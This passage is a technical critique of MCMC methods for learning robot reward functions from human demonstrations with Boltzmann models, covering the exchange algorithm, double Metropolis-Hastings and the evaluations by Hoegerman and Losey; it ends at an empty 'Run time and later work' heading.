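Hoegerman and Losey's third proposition is that the error from using the maximum vanishes as β goes to infinity. As β grows, the best trajectory dominates the others, and in their cup example the error shrinks toward zero. But the proof represents the integral by a finite set of trajectories that stays fixed as β increases. In a continuous space there are always trajectories close to the best one, and the width of the peak still affects Z however large β is.

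If the demonstrations are fixed and there are finitely many candidate rewards, the proposition still holds except at ties. The difference in shortfall between two rewards enters their odds as an exponential in β, which outweighs any ratio of widths once β is large enough. At a tie this difference is zero, so the ratio of widths still affects the exact odds. For example, the two rewards have equal shortfalls if the person holds the cup at s = π/12 (15 degrees). Using the maximum then gives each reward a probability of 50% at every β, but the exact probability of "horizontal" approaches 83% as β grows, because the horizontal reward is five times as steep.

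Holding the demonstrations fixed is unrealistic because, if β describes the person, people with larger β also give better demonstrations. In the one-number example with β = 10 and θ near 5, the model predicts demonstrations about 0.02 below 1, such as 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Their total distance from 1 is 0.06 instead of 0.6, and multiplying by β = 10 restores the 0.6. Using the maximum again gives the likelihood e^(−0.6θ) and a mean of 1.7, while the exact mean is about 6.6. The same happens at β = 1,000 with demonstrations a hundred times closer to 1. The exact mean remains about four times larger, or K + 1 times in general, however rational the person becomes.

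This failure occurs when different rewards agree on the best behavior and differ only in how sharply they penalize departures from it. If each θ has its own best trajectory at a smooth interior peak, increasingly precise demonstrations narrow the plausible values of θ to a small range around the right one, and the peak's width hardly varies over that range. On a robot, joint limits and table edges can keep the best trajectory the same while θ changes, so fixing the length of θ does not rule out the problem.

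According to the fourth proposition, the maximum is at least as accurate as uniform sampling as β goes to infinity, because a finite sample will sometimes miss the best trajectory. In the cup example, with ten sampled trajectories and 100 repetitions, Hoegerman and Losey found sampling more accurate at β = 0.5 and the maximum more accurate at β = 5. The argument requires the number of samples to stay fixed while β rises. In the one-number example, a designer could keep the relative error at 10% by increasing the number of draws roughly in proportion to β, but in ten dimensions the number of draws would have to grow like β^10.

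With a fixed sample, the ranking is plausible, though both posteriors it compares are wrong. For the same demonstrations at 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with β = 10, ten uniform draws all fall below 0.98 about 82% of the time, and the sampled posterior then increases toward θ = 20. The maximum approximation gives a posterior mean of 1.7, which is closer to the exact mean of 6.6, but its central 90% region, from 0.1 to 5.0, does not contain the exact mean.

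## The case for the exchange algorithm

Every quick approximation replaces Z(θ) with another number, and any error in that number ends up in the posterior. The exchange algorithm, developed by statisticians, does not need a value for Z(θ). At each step it simulates a data set whose normalizers cancel those of the real data. If the simulated data come exactly from the model, the sampler converges to the exact posterior.

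This was a surprise because Murray and Ghahramani had conjectured in 2004 that no tractable MCMC method could sample the correct posterior for general models of this kind. Murray and colleagues still held this view in 2006, but made an exception for models that permit exact simulation.

Møller, Pettitt and colleagues (2006) found a way to cancel the intractable normalizer Z from the acceptance ratio. They add an auxiliary variable to the Markov chain, an extra data set of the same kind as the observed one. With each proposed θ′, the sampler draws a new auxiliary data set from the model at θ′. The density of this draw contains Z(θ′), which cancels the Z(θ′) in the likelihood, and Z(θ) cancels in the same way. The designer must also choose a target distribution for the auxiliary data whose own normalizer does not vary with θ. The usual choice is the model at a fixed guess of the parameters.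 If the guess is poor, the sampler rejects most proposals, and it rejects some even when θ′ equals θ.

### How the exchange algorithm works

Murray and colleagues removed the need for a guess. Write D for the K real demonstrations, W for a set of K simulated ones, and f(D, θ) for the exponentiated total reward, exp(β Σ R(ξᵢ, θ)). The likelihood is then f(D, θ) / Z(θ)^K. With a symmetric proposal, the exchange algorithm runs as follows:

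1. Start from some value θ.
2. Propose a new value θ′ near θ.
3. Simulate a data set W from the Boltzmann model at θ′.
4. Compute a = [P(θ′) / P(θ)] × [f(D, θ′) / f(D, θ)] × [f(W, θ) / f(W, θ′)].
5. Accept θ′ with probability min(1, a), as in ordinary Metropolis-Hastings.
6. Discard W and repeat from step 2.

The exchange algorithm differs from ordinary Metropolis-Hastings only in replacing [Z(θ) / Z(θ′)]^K with f(W, θ) / f(W, θ′). Adding up the rewards of known trajectories is enough to evaluate every factor in a.

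The proof that this gives the right answer is short. A Markov chain leaves the posterior unchanged if it satisfies detailed balance, which means that a chain already distributed according to the posterior moves from θ to θ′ as often as from θ′ to θ. Consider the moves from θ to θ′ that use one particular simulated data set W. Apart from the proposal probability, which is the same in both directions, their frequency is

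[P(θ) f(D, θ) / (P(D) Z(θ)^K)] × [f(W, θ′) / Z(θ′)^K] × min(1, a)

The first bracket is the posterior at θ and the second is the probability of simulating W at θ′. Multiplying out gives

min{P(θ) f(D, θ) f(W, θ′), P(θ′) f(D, θ′) f(W, θ)} / (P(D) Z(θ)^K Z(θ′)^K)

Swapping θ and θ′ only reverses the order of the two terms in the braces and of the two normalizers, so reverse moves with the same W are equally frequent. Summing over all W gives detailed balance.

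The name comes from the model that Murray and colleagues used to derive the algorithm. In it, every possible θ has its own data set, and the real data belong to one of them. A move from θ to θ′ exchanges the two data sets, so that θ′ gets D and θ gets W. Each of the two parameter values has one data set before the exchange and one after it, so both normalizers appear in the numerator and denominator of the acceptance ratio and cancel. *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) shortens the proof further by treating θ, W and θ′ as one enlarged state. The proposed move swaps θ with θ′, and swapping them twice restores the original state, as a general theorem on reversible chains requires.

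### One move in the one-number example

With a linear reward, the acceptance ratio simplifies. Let Φ(D) be the feature totals summed over all real demonstrations and Φ(W) the same sum for the simulated ones. Then

a = [P(θ′) / P(θ)] × exp(β (θ′ − θ) · [Φ(D) − Φ(W)])

To test a new θ′, the robot simulates K demonstrations by a Boltzmann person with those reward parameters and compares their feature totals with those of the real demonstrations. If θ′ puts more weight on height than θ does, and the real person lifted the cup higher than the simulated one, the comparison favors moving to θ′.

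In the one-number example, suppose the chain is at θ = 3 and proposes θ′ = 5, the prior is flat, and the real demonstrations add up to 2.4. Since Z(3) is about 6.36 and Z(5) about 29.5, the true ratio of posterior densities is e^(2 × 2.4) × (6.36/29.5)³, or 1.22. The exchange algorithm avoids computing this ratio by drawing three behaviors at θ′ = 5. If these are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, which add up to 2.5, then a = e^(2 × (2.4 − 2.5)) = e^(−0.2), or 0.82. The chain accepts the move with probability 82%, whereas ordinary Metropolis-Hastings would always accept it.

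A different set of draws would have given a different ratio, but the ratios average to the true one. For a single draw w from the model at θ′,

E[f(w, θ) / f(w, θ′)] = ∫ [f(w, θ) / f(w, θ′)] × [f(w, θ′) / Z(θ′)] dw = Z(θ) / Z(θ′)

because f(w, θ′) cancels and leaves the integral that defines Z(θ). The auxiliary factor is thus an unbiased estimate of the ratio of normalizers from a single simulated data set. It is a crude estimate. In the move from 3 to 5, the estimated ratio has a mean of 1.22 and a standard deviation of about 1.20, and it falls below 1 about 59% of the time.

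Even so, the noise does not distort the posterior. On average over the auxiliary draws, the chain accepts the move from 3 to 5 with probability 79%, compared with 100% under ordinary Metropolis-Hastings, and the reverse move with probability 65%, compared with 82%. The noise lowers both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio is still 1.22. The chain therefore moves between the two values less often but still visits them in the right proportion.

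An unbiased estimate of the posterior ratio does not by itself guarantee that the chain targets the exact posterior. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo without Evaluating the Target* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) gives a sufficient condition. For any auxiliary draw, the estimated ratio times the posterior at θ times the probability of that draw in a proposal from θ to θ′ must equal the posterior at θ′ times the probability of the same draw in a proposal from θ′ to θ. The exchange algorithm meets this condition. Averaging the factors from several simulated data sets W does not meet it, so although the estimate would be less noisy and still unbiased, the chain would in general no longer target the exact posterior.

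#### Why K demonstrations need K draws

The likelihood of K demonstrations contains Z(θ)^K, so W must contain K independent draws from the model at θ′. Hoegerman and Losey's robot version of the method instead simulates one trajectory and raises its factor to the power K. This needs less simulation but biases the estimate, because the average of a power is not the power of the average. In the move from 3 to 5, cubing the factor of a single draw gives estimated ratios that average 2.6 instead of 1.22. Cubing magnifies the error in that draw, whereas high and low values among three separate draws partly offset each other.

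The number of simulations therefore grows with the amount of data. A run of 10,000 proposals with three demonstrations needs 30,000 exact simulations, and rejected proposals need as many as accepted ones. When corrections build on one another and have a joint normalizer, each proposal needs only one draw, but that draw must be a whole simulated sequence of corrections.

### Bridging, and the first tests

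If θ and θ′ are far apart, the data simulated at θ′ will look implausible under θ, and the chain will usually stay where it is. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by bridging. After drawing W exactly at θ′, the sampler changes it in steps, using Markov transitions for a series of distributions between the models at θ′ and θ. This replaces one large factor with a product of several smaller ones, which together vary less. With a linear reward, the usual intermediate distributions are Boltzmann models at reward parameters on the line from θ′ to θ.

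In the move from θ = 3 to θ = 5, the variance of the estimated ratio is 0.96 times its squared mean. One bridging level at θ = 4 would lower this to 0.35 if the transition there produced independent behaviors. Bridging needs no additional exact draws, because after the first one, ordinary Markov steps are enough as long as they satisfy detailed balance.

Murray and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a Gaussian with unknown precision (the inverse of its variance), where every quantity is computable. When they drew proposals directly from the posterior, ordinary Metropolis-Hastings would have accepted all of them, so every rejection was due to the auxiliary draws. Without bridging, the exchange algorithm could do considerably worse here than the method of Møller and colleagues with a well-chosen guess. With one bridging level, it matched the bridged version of that method. A few levels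 gave most of the improvement, but getting close to 100% acceptance required many.

In real problems, we cannot draw proposals from the posterior. With small Gaussian steps around the current value, the exchange algorithm quickly reached the acceptance rate of the sampler that used the true normalizer, while the competing method did much worse. As the step size shrinks to zero, W becomes equally plausible under the current and proposed parameter values, so the exchange algorithm accepts nearly every proposal.

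The harder test was an Ising model, in which neighboring points on a grid tend to take the same value, +1 or −1. On a 10 × 30 grid, the exchange algorithm produced a larger number of effectively independent samples per unit of computation than the older method, with or without bridging. Only the first bridging level improved sampling enough to justify the extra computation.

### Convergence and lost efficiency

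A chain with the right target is of little use if it takes too long to converge. The usual standard is geometric convergence, in which the distance between the chain's distribution and the posterior shrinks at least as fast as the powers of some number below 1. Geometric convergence guarantees a central limit theorem, so the error of an estimated mean falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. A chain that converges more slowly can give estimates with infinite variance.

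*On the Theoretical Properties of the Exchange Algorithm* (Wang, 2020) gives conditions under which the exchange algorithm converges geometrically. If θ is bounded, as in the one-number example, it usually does so whenever ordinary Metropolis-Hastings would. For unbounded θ, the result requires a symmetric random-walk proposal, a posterior whose tails fall off fast enough, and a model whose predictions change continuously with θ at a rate that does not depend on the value of θ.

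Boltzmann models with linear rewards fit these conditions well. Wang proves the continuity requirement for one-parameter exponential families with bounded statistics. A linear-reward Boltzmann model is an exponential family whose statistics are the feature totals, which are bounded if the arm's reach and the task's duration are limited. The argument extends to several reward parameters, and a Gaussian prior then makes the tails light enough. However, the theorems do not give the convergence rate, and a rate just below 1 could still mean a very long run.

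The exchange algorithm can fail to converge geometrically if its proposals are poorly chosen. In Wang's counterexample, the data follow an exponential distribution with unknown rate θ, and every proposal is a fresh draw from the posterior. With these proposals, ordinary Metropolis-Hastings would sample the posterior exactly after one step. The exchange chain can get stuck at very large θ, where data simulated at any typical θ′ are so implausible that it rejects nearly every proposal. Exchange does best with short steps, even though they would slow ordinary Metropolis-Hastings.

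Wang also proves that the exchange algorithm is never more likely to move from θ to a different θ′ than ordinary Metropolis-Hastings with the same proposal. The acceptance probability is capped at 1, so estimates of the acceptance ratio above 1 don't raise it further, while estimates below 1 lower it. In long runs, the exchange algorithm's estimates of posterior averages therefore have at least as much variance as those from Metropolis-Hastings. It can still approach the posterior faster from a bad starting point. In Wang's example with two parameter values, Metropolis-Hastings alternates between them forever, while the exchange algorithm rejects half its proposals and reaches the posterior in one step.

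Yuan and Wang give a lower bound on how often the exchange algorithm makes each move. Its rate is at least the ideal algorithm's rate multiplied by the overlap between the distributions of data sets that the model generates at θ and at θ′. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if no data set could come from both. For three demonstrations at θ = 3 and θ = 5, the overlap is about 0.72, and the exchange algorithm's actual rate was 0.79 times the ideal rate.

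### Does the number of draws have to match the data?

In *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026) call the strict link between the number of demonstrations and the number of auxiliary draws an "artificial bottleneck" on controlling the variance of the estimates. Because of this link, a designer with spare computing time cannot simply use it for more draws.

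This complaint is fair about computation but weaker about variance, because the designer also chooses the step size. With a single reward parameter, the logarithm of the auxiliary factor has a standard deviation of |θ′ − θ| × β√(K Var Φ), where Var Φ is the variance of the feature total of one simulated demonstration at θ′. With many demonstrations, the posterior standard deviation is roughly 1/(β√(K Var Φ)). The noise in the logarithm is therefore about equal to the step size in posterior standard deviations, and it does not grow with K if the steps shrink with the posterior. The approximation is already good with three demonstrations, where a step from θ = 3 to θ′ = 5 is 0.59 posterior standard deviations and the noise is 0.63.

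Chen and colleagues' remedy avoids simulating from the full model. They study networks of linked variables, such as the Ising model, which become easy when one sets all the links to zero. Each variable is then independent of the rest, so the normalizer z(φ) of this independence model is a product of small sums, and drawing from it is trivial. Importance sampling then gives an unbiased estimate of the ratio between the full normalizer and the easy one:

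z(θ) / z(φ) ≈ (1/N) Σ f(yⱼ, θ) / f(yⱼ, φ), with each yⱼ drawn from the independence model

N can be as large as the designer likes, whatever the number of observations.

But the likelihood of n observations needs 1/z(θ)^n, and inverting the estimate would again introduce a bias. Chen and colleagues therefore expand the inverse power as an infinite series, cut the series off at a random point, and divide each term by the probability of reaching it. The result is unbiased but sometimes negative, so it cannot serve directly as a probability. Their sampler uses its absolute value, then corrects the final averages by weighting each sample by the recorded sign. They also offer a version that needs less computation, which plugs the estimated ratio into the acceptance rule. This version no longer targets the exact posterior, but under their conditions the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

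On Ising models with 100 variables, the unbiased version took about 344 minutes and the exchange algorithm 82, but the unbiased version produced more than three times as many effective samples per minute. This comparison calls for some caution because the exchange algorithm used approximate auxiliary draws, since exact ones would have taken much longer. Also, the formula for effective samples accounts for correlation between successive draws but not for the information lost when positive and negative signs cancel. All the samplers estimated the true parameters about equally well.

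A test on real data was less reassuring. Chen and colleagues fitted a network of 50 films to the ratings of 448 viewers and classified each estimated link as positive, negative or negligible. The unbiased sampler and the exchange algorithm agreed on only 54% of the links, although both were meant to sample the same posterior. At least one of them must have been far from that posterior after 10,000 steps.

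A suitable independence model is hard to find for a robot arm. The height of the hand depends on all the earlier motion, so a model that treated every time step as independent would produce mostly impossible or pointless trajectories, and its importance weights would vary as much as those of uniform sampling. This approach suits problems in which the dependencies between variables are sparse or weak.

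### What exact simulation requires

*Bayesian computation for statistical models with intractable normalizing constants* (2008) describes the method of Møller and colleagues as replacing, in a sense, the computation of Z with perfect sampling, which is simulation that is exact after a finite amount of work. The exchange algorithm does the same. An ordinary Markov chain run for a finite time is not exact, because its end point still depends slightly on where it started.

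Rejection sampling is the simplest exact method. It draws a candidate from a distribution that is easy to sample from, called the envelope, and keeps it with a probability proportional to its target density divided by its envelope density. The constant of proportionality must be small enough that this probability never exceeds 1. The kept candidates are exact, independent draws from the target, and the average number of attempts per kept candidate depends on how closely the envelope fits the target.

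Fallaize and Kypraios (2018), in *Exact Bayesian Inference for the Bingham Distribution*, show that the exchange algorithm works well when rejection sampling has a good envelope. The Bingham distribution describes directions in space without a preferred sign, such as the axes of an earthquake. Its normalizer has no closed form in general, but an efficient rejection sampler was already available. With 100 observations, each proposal needed 100 exact draws, and the chain accepted between 25% and 30% of its proposals and mixed well. The data entered the calculation only through a few totals, as they do with a linear reward.

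Exact sampling is much harder for trajectories. In the one-number example with a uniform envelope, a behavior x is accepted with probability e^(θx) / e^θ, and at θ = 5 one draw takes about five attempts. If behavior consists of ten such numbers and the sampler has to accept or reject them together, one draw takes about 10 million attempts. The sampler also needs an upper limit on the reward of any trajectory, and the draws are inexact if that limit is too low. Finding the limit for an arm among obstacles means solving a planning problem with a guarantee, for every proposed θ′. A tighter envelope would reduce the number of attempts, but it would still have to cover every trajectory.

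Coupling from the past, which Propp and Wilson introduced in 1996, turns a Markov chain into an exact sampler. The method starts one copy of the chain from every possible state at some time in the past and drives all the copies with the same random numbers. If the copies have all merged by the present, their common state does not depend on where they started and is an exact draw. Otherwise, the method starts further back and reuses the same random numbers for the steps already simulated.

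Following every copy is infeasible in a large model, so practical versions track sets of states. *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2017) calls these bounding chains and notes that building such a sampler is not trivial in general. In an Ising model whose neighbors attract each other, following the all-plus and all-minus states is enough, because every other copy stays between them. An arm's trajectories have no such order. Raising the elbow may make it better to raise the wrist in one posture and worse in another, depending on the obstacles. The copies must also become identical, and continuous trajectories can get close without doing so. Exact draws are feasible in a small grid world with predictable motion, but the calculation that produces them also gives Z.

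Even in statistics, exact draws are uncommon. Haran and colleagues found perfect sampling unworkable in every example in their review, including a network of marriages among only 16 Florentine families. *Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference for Markov Random Fields via Gradient-Informed Grid Selection* (2026) uses an approximate exchange algorithm for the Potts model, a version of the Ising model with more than two values, because exact sampling, though possible, would be significantly slower. *Two-Loop Stochastic Mirror Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling* (2026) also uses an approximate exchange step, for a network of counts. The most common substitute for an exact draw is the end point of a short inner Markov chain, which is much easier to produce, but the sampler is then no longer guaranteed to target the exact posterior.

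## Double Metropolis-Hastings in robot reward learning

In 2010 Faming Liang proposed double Metropolis-Hastings (double MH), a version of the exchange algorithm that does not need exact draws. It simulates the auxiliary behavior with a second, inner Markov chain, which holds the proposed θ′ fixed and takes Metropolis-Hastings steps through the space of trajectories. Z(θ′) cancels from the inner chain's acceptance ratio, so a robot can run this chain with only a reward function and a model of the physics. After m steps, the algorithm treats the end point as an exact draw and uses it to decide whether the outer chain moves from θ to θ′. Hoegerman and Losey introduced the method to robot reward learning in 2023.

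### What a short inner chain does to the posterior

The proof that the exchange algorithm works requires the simulated data set W to have the density f(W, θ′)/Z(θ′)^K. Double MH instead uses the end point of an m-step chain as W. This end point has a different density, which depends on where the chain started, so the normalizers no longer cancel exactly. Chen and colleagues write that this substitution "destroys the theoretical validity of the exchange algorithm". Haran and colleagues add that the theory for double MH requires the inner and outer chains to increase in length together, which is impractical.

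The direction of the error depends on where the inner chain starts. Suppose the algorithm starts one inner chain at each real demonstration. With no inner steps, W equals the real data, the two sets of feature totals cancel, and the outer chain samples from the prior. With a few steps, the simulated behavior still resembles the demonstrations, so the data look less informative than they are.

In a simple model of the inner chain, each simulated behavior has probability c of still being the demonstration it started from and is otherwise an exact draw. The logarithm of the auxiliary comparison is then on average 1 − c times its correct value. If the outer steps are small, only this average matters, and the outer chain samples from a posterior whose likelihood is raised to the power 1 − c. At c = 0.5, the three demonstrations in the one-number example count as one and a half. The posterior mean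 rises from 6.2 to about 7.3, closer to the prior mean of 10, and the standard deviation rises from 3.4 to about 4.5.

This error at least makes the robot too cautious. Starting the inner chain at a random behavior can make it not cautious enough. If half the simulated behaviors are still uniform draws, with an average of 0.5, the simulated average stays below 0.75 even at the largest θ. The real average is 0.8, so the comparison always favors a larger θ, and the posterior concentrates at the upper end of the prior's range, as it does when a designer leaves out Z.

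In robotics, the inner chain may also fail to reach some kinds of behavior. If a demonstration passes to the left of an obstacle, small changes to the trajectory will rarely move it to the right, because the trajectories in between hit the obstacle. If the inner chain explores the left side thoroughly but never crosses, the resulting posterior is correct for a person who considered only going left. That may be a reasonable model of some people, but the designer did not choose it, and running the chain longer would change it.

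Everitt (2012), in *Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Latent Markov Random Fields and Social Networks*, replaced exact draws with Markov chains when fitting Ising models and social networks to noisy observations, and found that the inexactness had little practical effect in his examples. He needed the bridging steps of Murray and colleagues to get reasonable performance. His result may not carry over to robot reward learning, because he modeled pixels and network links, and how fast an inner chain converges depends on the model.

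### Error bounds for noisy chains

Double MH is one of many samplers that replace a correct acceptance rule with an approximate one. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (Alquier, Friel and colleagues, 2014) bounds the resulting error using a theorem from Mitrophanov (2005). The theorem compares an ideal chain with an approximate one using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

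Suppose that the ideal chain comes within Cρⁿ of its target after n steps from any starting point, where ρ is less than 1. Let d be the largest distance, over all θ, between the distributions of the two chains after a single step from θ. Then after any number of steps from the same start, the chains differ by at most

[λ + Cρ^λ / (1 − ρ)] × d, where λ is log(1/C) / log ρ, rounded up

The bound does not grow with the number of steps, because the effect of each error fades as the ideal chain converges. Slower convergence makes the bound larger. With C = 1, the factor in front of d is 1/(1 − ρ), so a chain with ρ = 0.99 can magnify a one-step error a hundredfold.

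The natural ideal chain for double MH is the exchange algorithm. Because acceptance probabilities lie between 0 and 1, d is at most the distance between the simulated data set W and an exact one. If each of K separate inner chains ends within ε of the model, W is within Kε of an exact data set. Suppose an inner chain's distance from the model after m steps is at most 0.9^m. Keeping d below 0.001 then takes 76 inner steps per demonstration with three demonstrations, and 98 with 30. If d is below 0.001 and ρ = 0.99, no posterior probability is off by more than 0.1.

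The bound shows that lengthening the inner chains can make double MH as accurate as desired, provided the rest of the acceptance rule is correct. But a designer cannot use it to pick m for a robot arm among obstacles, because nobody knows ρ or the inner chain's rate. Haran and colleagues instead choose the inner length with a diagnostic computed from the samples.

Alquier and colleagues also studied a noisy exchange algorithm, which simulates N auxiliary data sets at θ′ and averages their factors. It is the exchange algorithm when N = 1 and becomes ordinary Metropolis-Hastings as N goes to infinity. For finite N above 1, it generally does not target the exact posterior. If the parameters are bounded, and the prior and proposal densities are bounded above and away from zero, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

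However, the constant in front of 1/√N includes exp(4TS), where T is the largest possible size of θ and S is the largest possible feature total. In the one-number example, θ is at most 20 and each of the three behaviors has a feature value of at most 1, so this factor is e^240. The theorem therefore gives the rate at which the error falls but no useful limit on its size.

Alquier and colleagues' experiment is more encouraging. They simulated 20 Ising grids of 16 × 16 points, small enough to compute each exact posterior in 36.5 minutes, and ran every sampler for 30 seconds per grid. The noisy exchange algorithm, with 100 extra auxiliary draws per step, estimated the posterior mean with much less bias than the standard exchange algorithm. The noisy algorithm's target was slightly wrong, but it moved around the posterior faster. The standard algorithm was not strictly exact here either, because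 it took its auxiliary draws from an inner chain of 1,000 iterations.

### Hoegerman and Losey's algorithm

Hoegerman and Losey describe their version of double MH as a way to learn rewards asymptotically in continuous spaces. For K independent demonstrations it runs as follows:

1. Draw a starting θ from the prior.
2. Propose a new value θ′ near θ.
3. Pick one of the K demonstrations at random and call it w.
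4. Propose a trajectory w′ near w, and replace w with it with probability min(1, exp(β[R(w′, θ′) − R(w, θ′)])). Repeat this for a fixed number of inner steps.
5. Compute a = [P(θ′)/P(θ)] × exp(β Σ [R(ξᵢ, θ′) − R(ξᵢ, θ) − R(w, θ′) + R(w, θ)]), where the sum runs over the K demonstrations.
6. Move to θ′ with probability min(1, a), and go back to step 2.

The designer sets the number of outer steps, the number of inner steps and β. The method also works on single actions instead of trajectories, with Q-values in place of rewards, but the robot then has to plan for every θ′.

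When corrections build on one another, Hoegerman and Losey score the whole sequence at once. One total reward they give, following Li and colleagues, is

R(D, θ) = Σ [R(ξᵢ, θ) − ‖ξᵢ − ξᵢ₋₁‖²], summed from i = 2 to K

The squared distance penalizes large changes from one correction to the next, so under the model, a person is likely to improve the motion gradually. The inner chain must now sample whole sequences of corrections, but one simulated sequence per proposal is enough.

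### One simulated trajectory for all the demonstrations

For independent demonstrations, step 5 uses the same simulated trajectory w in all K terms of the sum. The inner chain simulates w only once, so the density of w contains one factor of 1/Z(θ′), not the K factors that K independent trajectories would give. The normalizers cancel in the printed formula because it pairs each demonstration with a copy of w, but these copies are not independent draws. Detailed balance with respect to the posterior therefore fails for K greater than 1, even if w is an exact draw.

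The one-number example shows the size of the error. Let θ be either 3 or 5, with equal prior probability, let the chain always propose the other value, and let w be exact. The three demonstrations add up to 2.4, so the rule for moving from 3 to 5 is

a = exp(2 × (2.4 − 3w)) = exp(6 × (0.8 − w)), with w drawn at θ′ = 5

A draw below 0.8 guarantees acceptance, and this happens with probability (e⁴ − 1)/(e⁵ − 1), or 0.364. Draws above 0.8 contribute another 0.336:

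∫ exp(6 × (0.8 − w)) × 5e^(5w) / (e⁵ − 1) dw, from w = 0.8 to 1

The chain therefore accepts the upward move with probability 0.70. For the downward move, w is drawn from the model at θ′ = 3, and the chain always accepts if w is above 0.8. Draws above 0.8 contribute 0.475 to the acceptance probability and draws below it contribute 0.192, for a total of 0.67. The long-run odds of θ = 5 against θ = 3 are the upward acceptance probability divided by the downward one.

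| Treatment of the normalizer | Accepts 3 → 5 | Accepts 5 → 3 | Long-run odds of 5 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed exactly | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Three independent draws | 0.79 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| One draw used three times | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.05 |

With three demonstrations the error is small, and smaller outer steps reduce it. If the chain can also stop at 4 and moves only one unit at a time, the odds of 5 against 3 are 1.11.

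More demonstrations make the error much larger. Suppose the person gives 30 demonstrations, again averaging 0.8, and the chain moves between neighboring points on a grid with a spacing of 0.5, about half the exact posterior's standard deviation. The exact odds for the value 5 over the value 3 are now 7.4. Reusing one draw gives odds of 0.66, so the chain wrongly favors 3. Its most probable grid point is 3.5, while the exact posterior peaks near 4.8.

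Because the sum contains 30 copies of the same simulated behavior w, acceptance depends almost entirely on whether w is above or below 0.8. The chain nearly always accepts an increase in θ if w is below 0.8 and a decrease if w is above it. These moves balance where the median simulated behavior is 0.8, which happens near θ = 3.3. The correct posterior peaks where the *mean* is 0.8, which is at a different θ because the model's predictions cluster near 1 with a tail toward 0.

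A longer inner chain cannot fix this, because the calculation assumes perfect draws. So the claim that the method learns the reward asymptotically holds for a single demonstration and for a sequence of corrections with one joint normalizer, but not for several independent demonstrations.

The problem can be fixed by returning to the original exchange rule and pairing each demonstration with its own independent draw at θ′. A robot can do this by running K separate inner chains, one from each demonstration, which takes K times as many simulated trajectories per proposal. Shortening the outer steps instead would not save any simulation. The noise in log a is √K times larger with one reused draw than with K separate ones, so the steps would have to be √K times shorter to compensate, and a random walk would then need about K times as many steps to cover the same distance.

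Hoegerman's 2024 thesis gives the same acceptance formula, again with one reused trajectory, but its pseudocode divides R(ξᵢ, θ′) by R(ξᵢ, θ) where the paper's subtracts. In the one-number example, that quotient is θ′/θ for every behavior, so the terms for real and simulated behavior would cancel and the chain would return the prior. The division is presumably a misprint, since the acceptance formula after the pseudocode implies differences.

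### Simulated people

Hoegerman and Losey compared double MH with the three robotics approximations, which leave out Z, average over sampled trajectories, or use the best trajectory. They tested all four in three simulated tasks with two features each:

- In Push, the reward traded off how far the robot pushed a box against how far the robot itself traveled.
- In Close, the robot had to push a door shut while keeping its hand near the table.
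- In Pour, it had to pour coffee at a set position, and the features were the distance traveled and how upright it held the cup.

In each task, each of 100 simulated people had a true θ drawn uniformly at random and gave K = 3 independent demonstrations sampled from the Boltzmann model. The experimenters ran this at β = 5 and β = 25, values they chose from preliminary runs in which simulated people behaved almost randomly when β was below 5 and always chose the best trajectory when it was above 25. The robot had an accurate model of the physics.

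Double MH had the lowest average error in every task at both values of β, and leaving out Z had the highest. For Push at β = 5, the t statistics for double MH's advantage were 7.8 over leaving out Z, 3.0 over sampling and 3.7 over using the best trajectory, each with 99 degrees of freedom. Dividing each by √100 gives average advantages of 0.78, 0.30 and 0.37 standard deviations of the per-person difference in error. If those differences were normally distributed, double MH would have beaten sampling for about 62 of every 100 simulated people, which is a real but modest advantage.

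The reused trajectory may have made double MH look worse here than a correct version would, but the effect was probably minor because K = 3 is small. The comparison with sampling also depends on the number of sampled trajectories, and a designer who can sample more would narrow the gap.

The error in all of these comparisons is the distance between the true θ and the posterior mean. Hoegerman and Losey did not measure coverage, the fraction of cases in which a credible region contains the true θ. A good posterior mean is some evidence of a good posterior, because when the true θ comes from the prior, no estimate has a lower average squared error than the exact posterior mean. But the mean gives little information about the posterior's width. If the exact posterior is bell-shaped and the prior is flat, a method that gave every demonstration half or double its proper weight would still have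 the correct posterior mean. Its 90% intervals, however, would contain the true θ 98% of the time with half weight and only 76% of the time with double weight.

### Real people correcting a robot arm

Hoegerman and Losey's user study had ten participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before. The participants physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks. In Press, which had four features, the arm had to press a button and reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In Reach, which had three features, the arm offered the person coffee and then moved away. Push also had three features and resembled the simulated task.

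Each participant taught three values of θ per task. For each value, they first watched the robot perform the best motion, then corrected the arm step by step as it followed a different motion. This gave the experimenters a true θ to compare estimates with, which people's ordinary behavior does not provide. It also made the task easier than everyday teaching, because participants had just seen the best motion.

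Hoegerman and Losey ran all four methods on the recorded corrections, once treating the corrections as independent and once as a connected sequence. They simulated alternative sequences by adding uniform noise to the waypoints of the robot's initial trajectory. They measured the error in the estimate of θ and the regret, which is the reward the robot loses under the true θ by following the best trajectory under its estimate.

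Treating the corrections as connected lowered the error, with F(1, 29) = 10.1. Hoegerman and Losey report p < 0.001, but an F of 10.1 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to p of about 0.0035, which is still significant. The 29 degrees of freedom also suggest that the test counted 30 separate units, which matches ten people doing three tasks each. Three results from one person are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the test implies.

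People had evidently been fixing problems caused by their own earlier pushes, as in the two-armed grocery example of Li and colleagues. For double MH, comparing independent and connected corrections mixes two effects, because only the independent version reuses one simulated trajectory across several normalizers.

Among the methods that treated corrections as connected, double MH had lower error and lower regret than each of the other three (p < 0.001). This is the stronger half of the evidence for double MH, because the connected version requires only a single simulated sequence. The lower regret shows that the more accurate estimates also led to better motions. Like the simulations, though, the study tested a point estimate, and it did not check whether the robot had an appropriate level of uncertainty about what its ten teachers wanted.

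### Run time and later work

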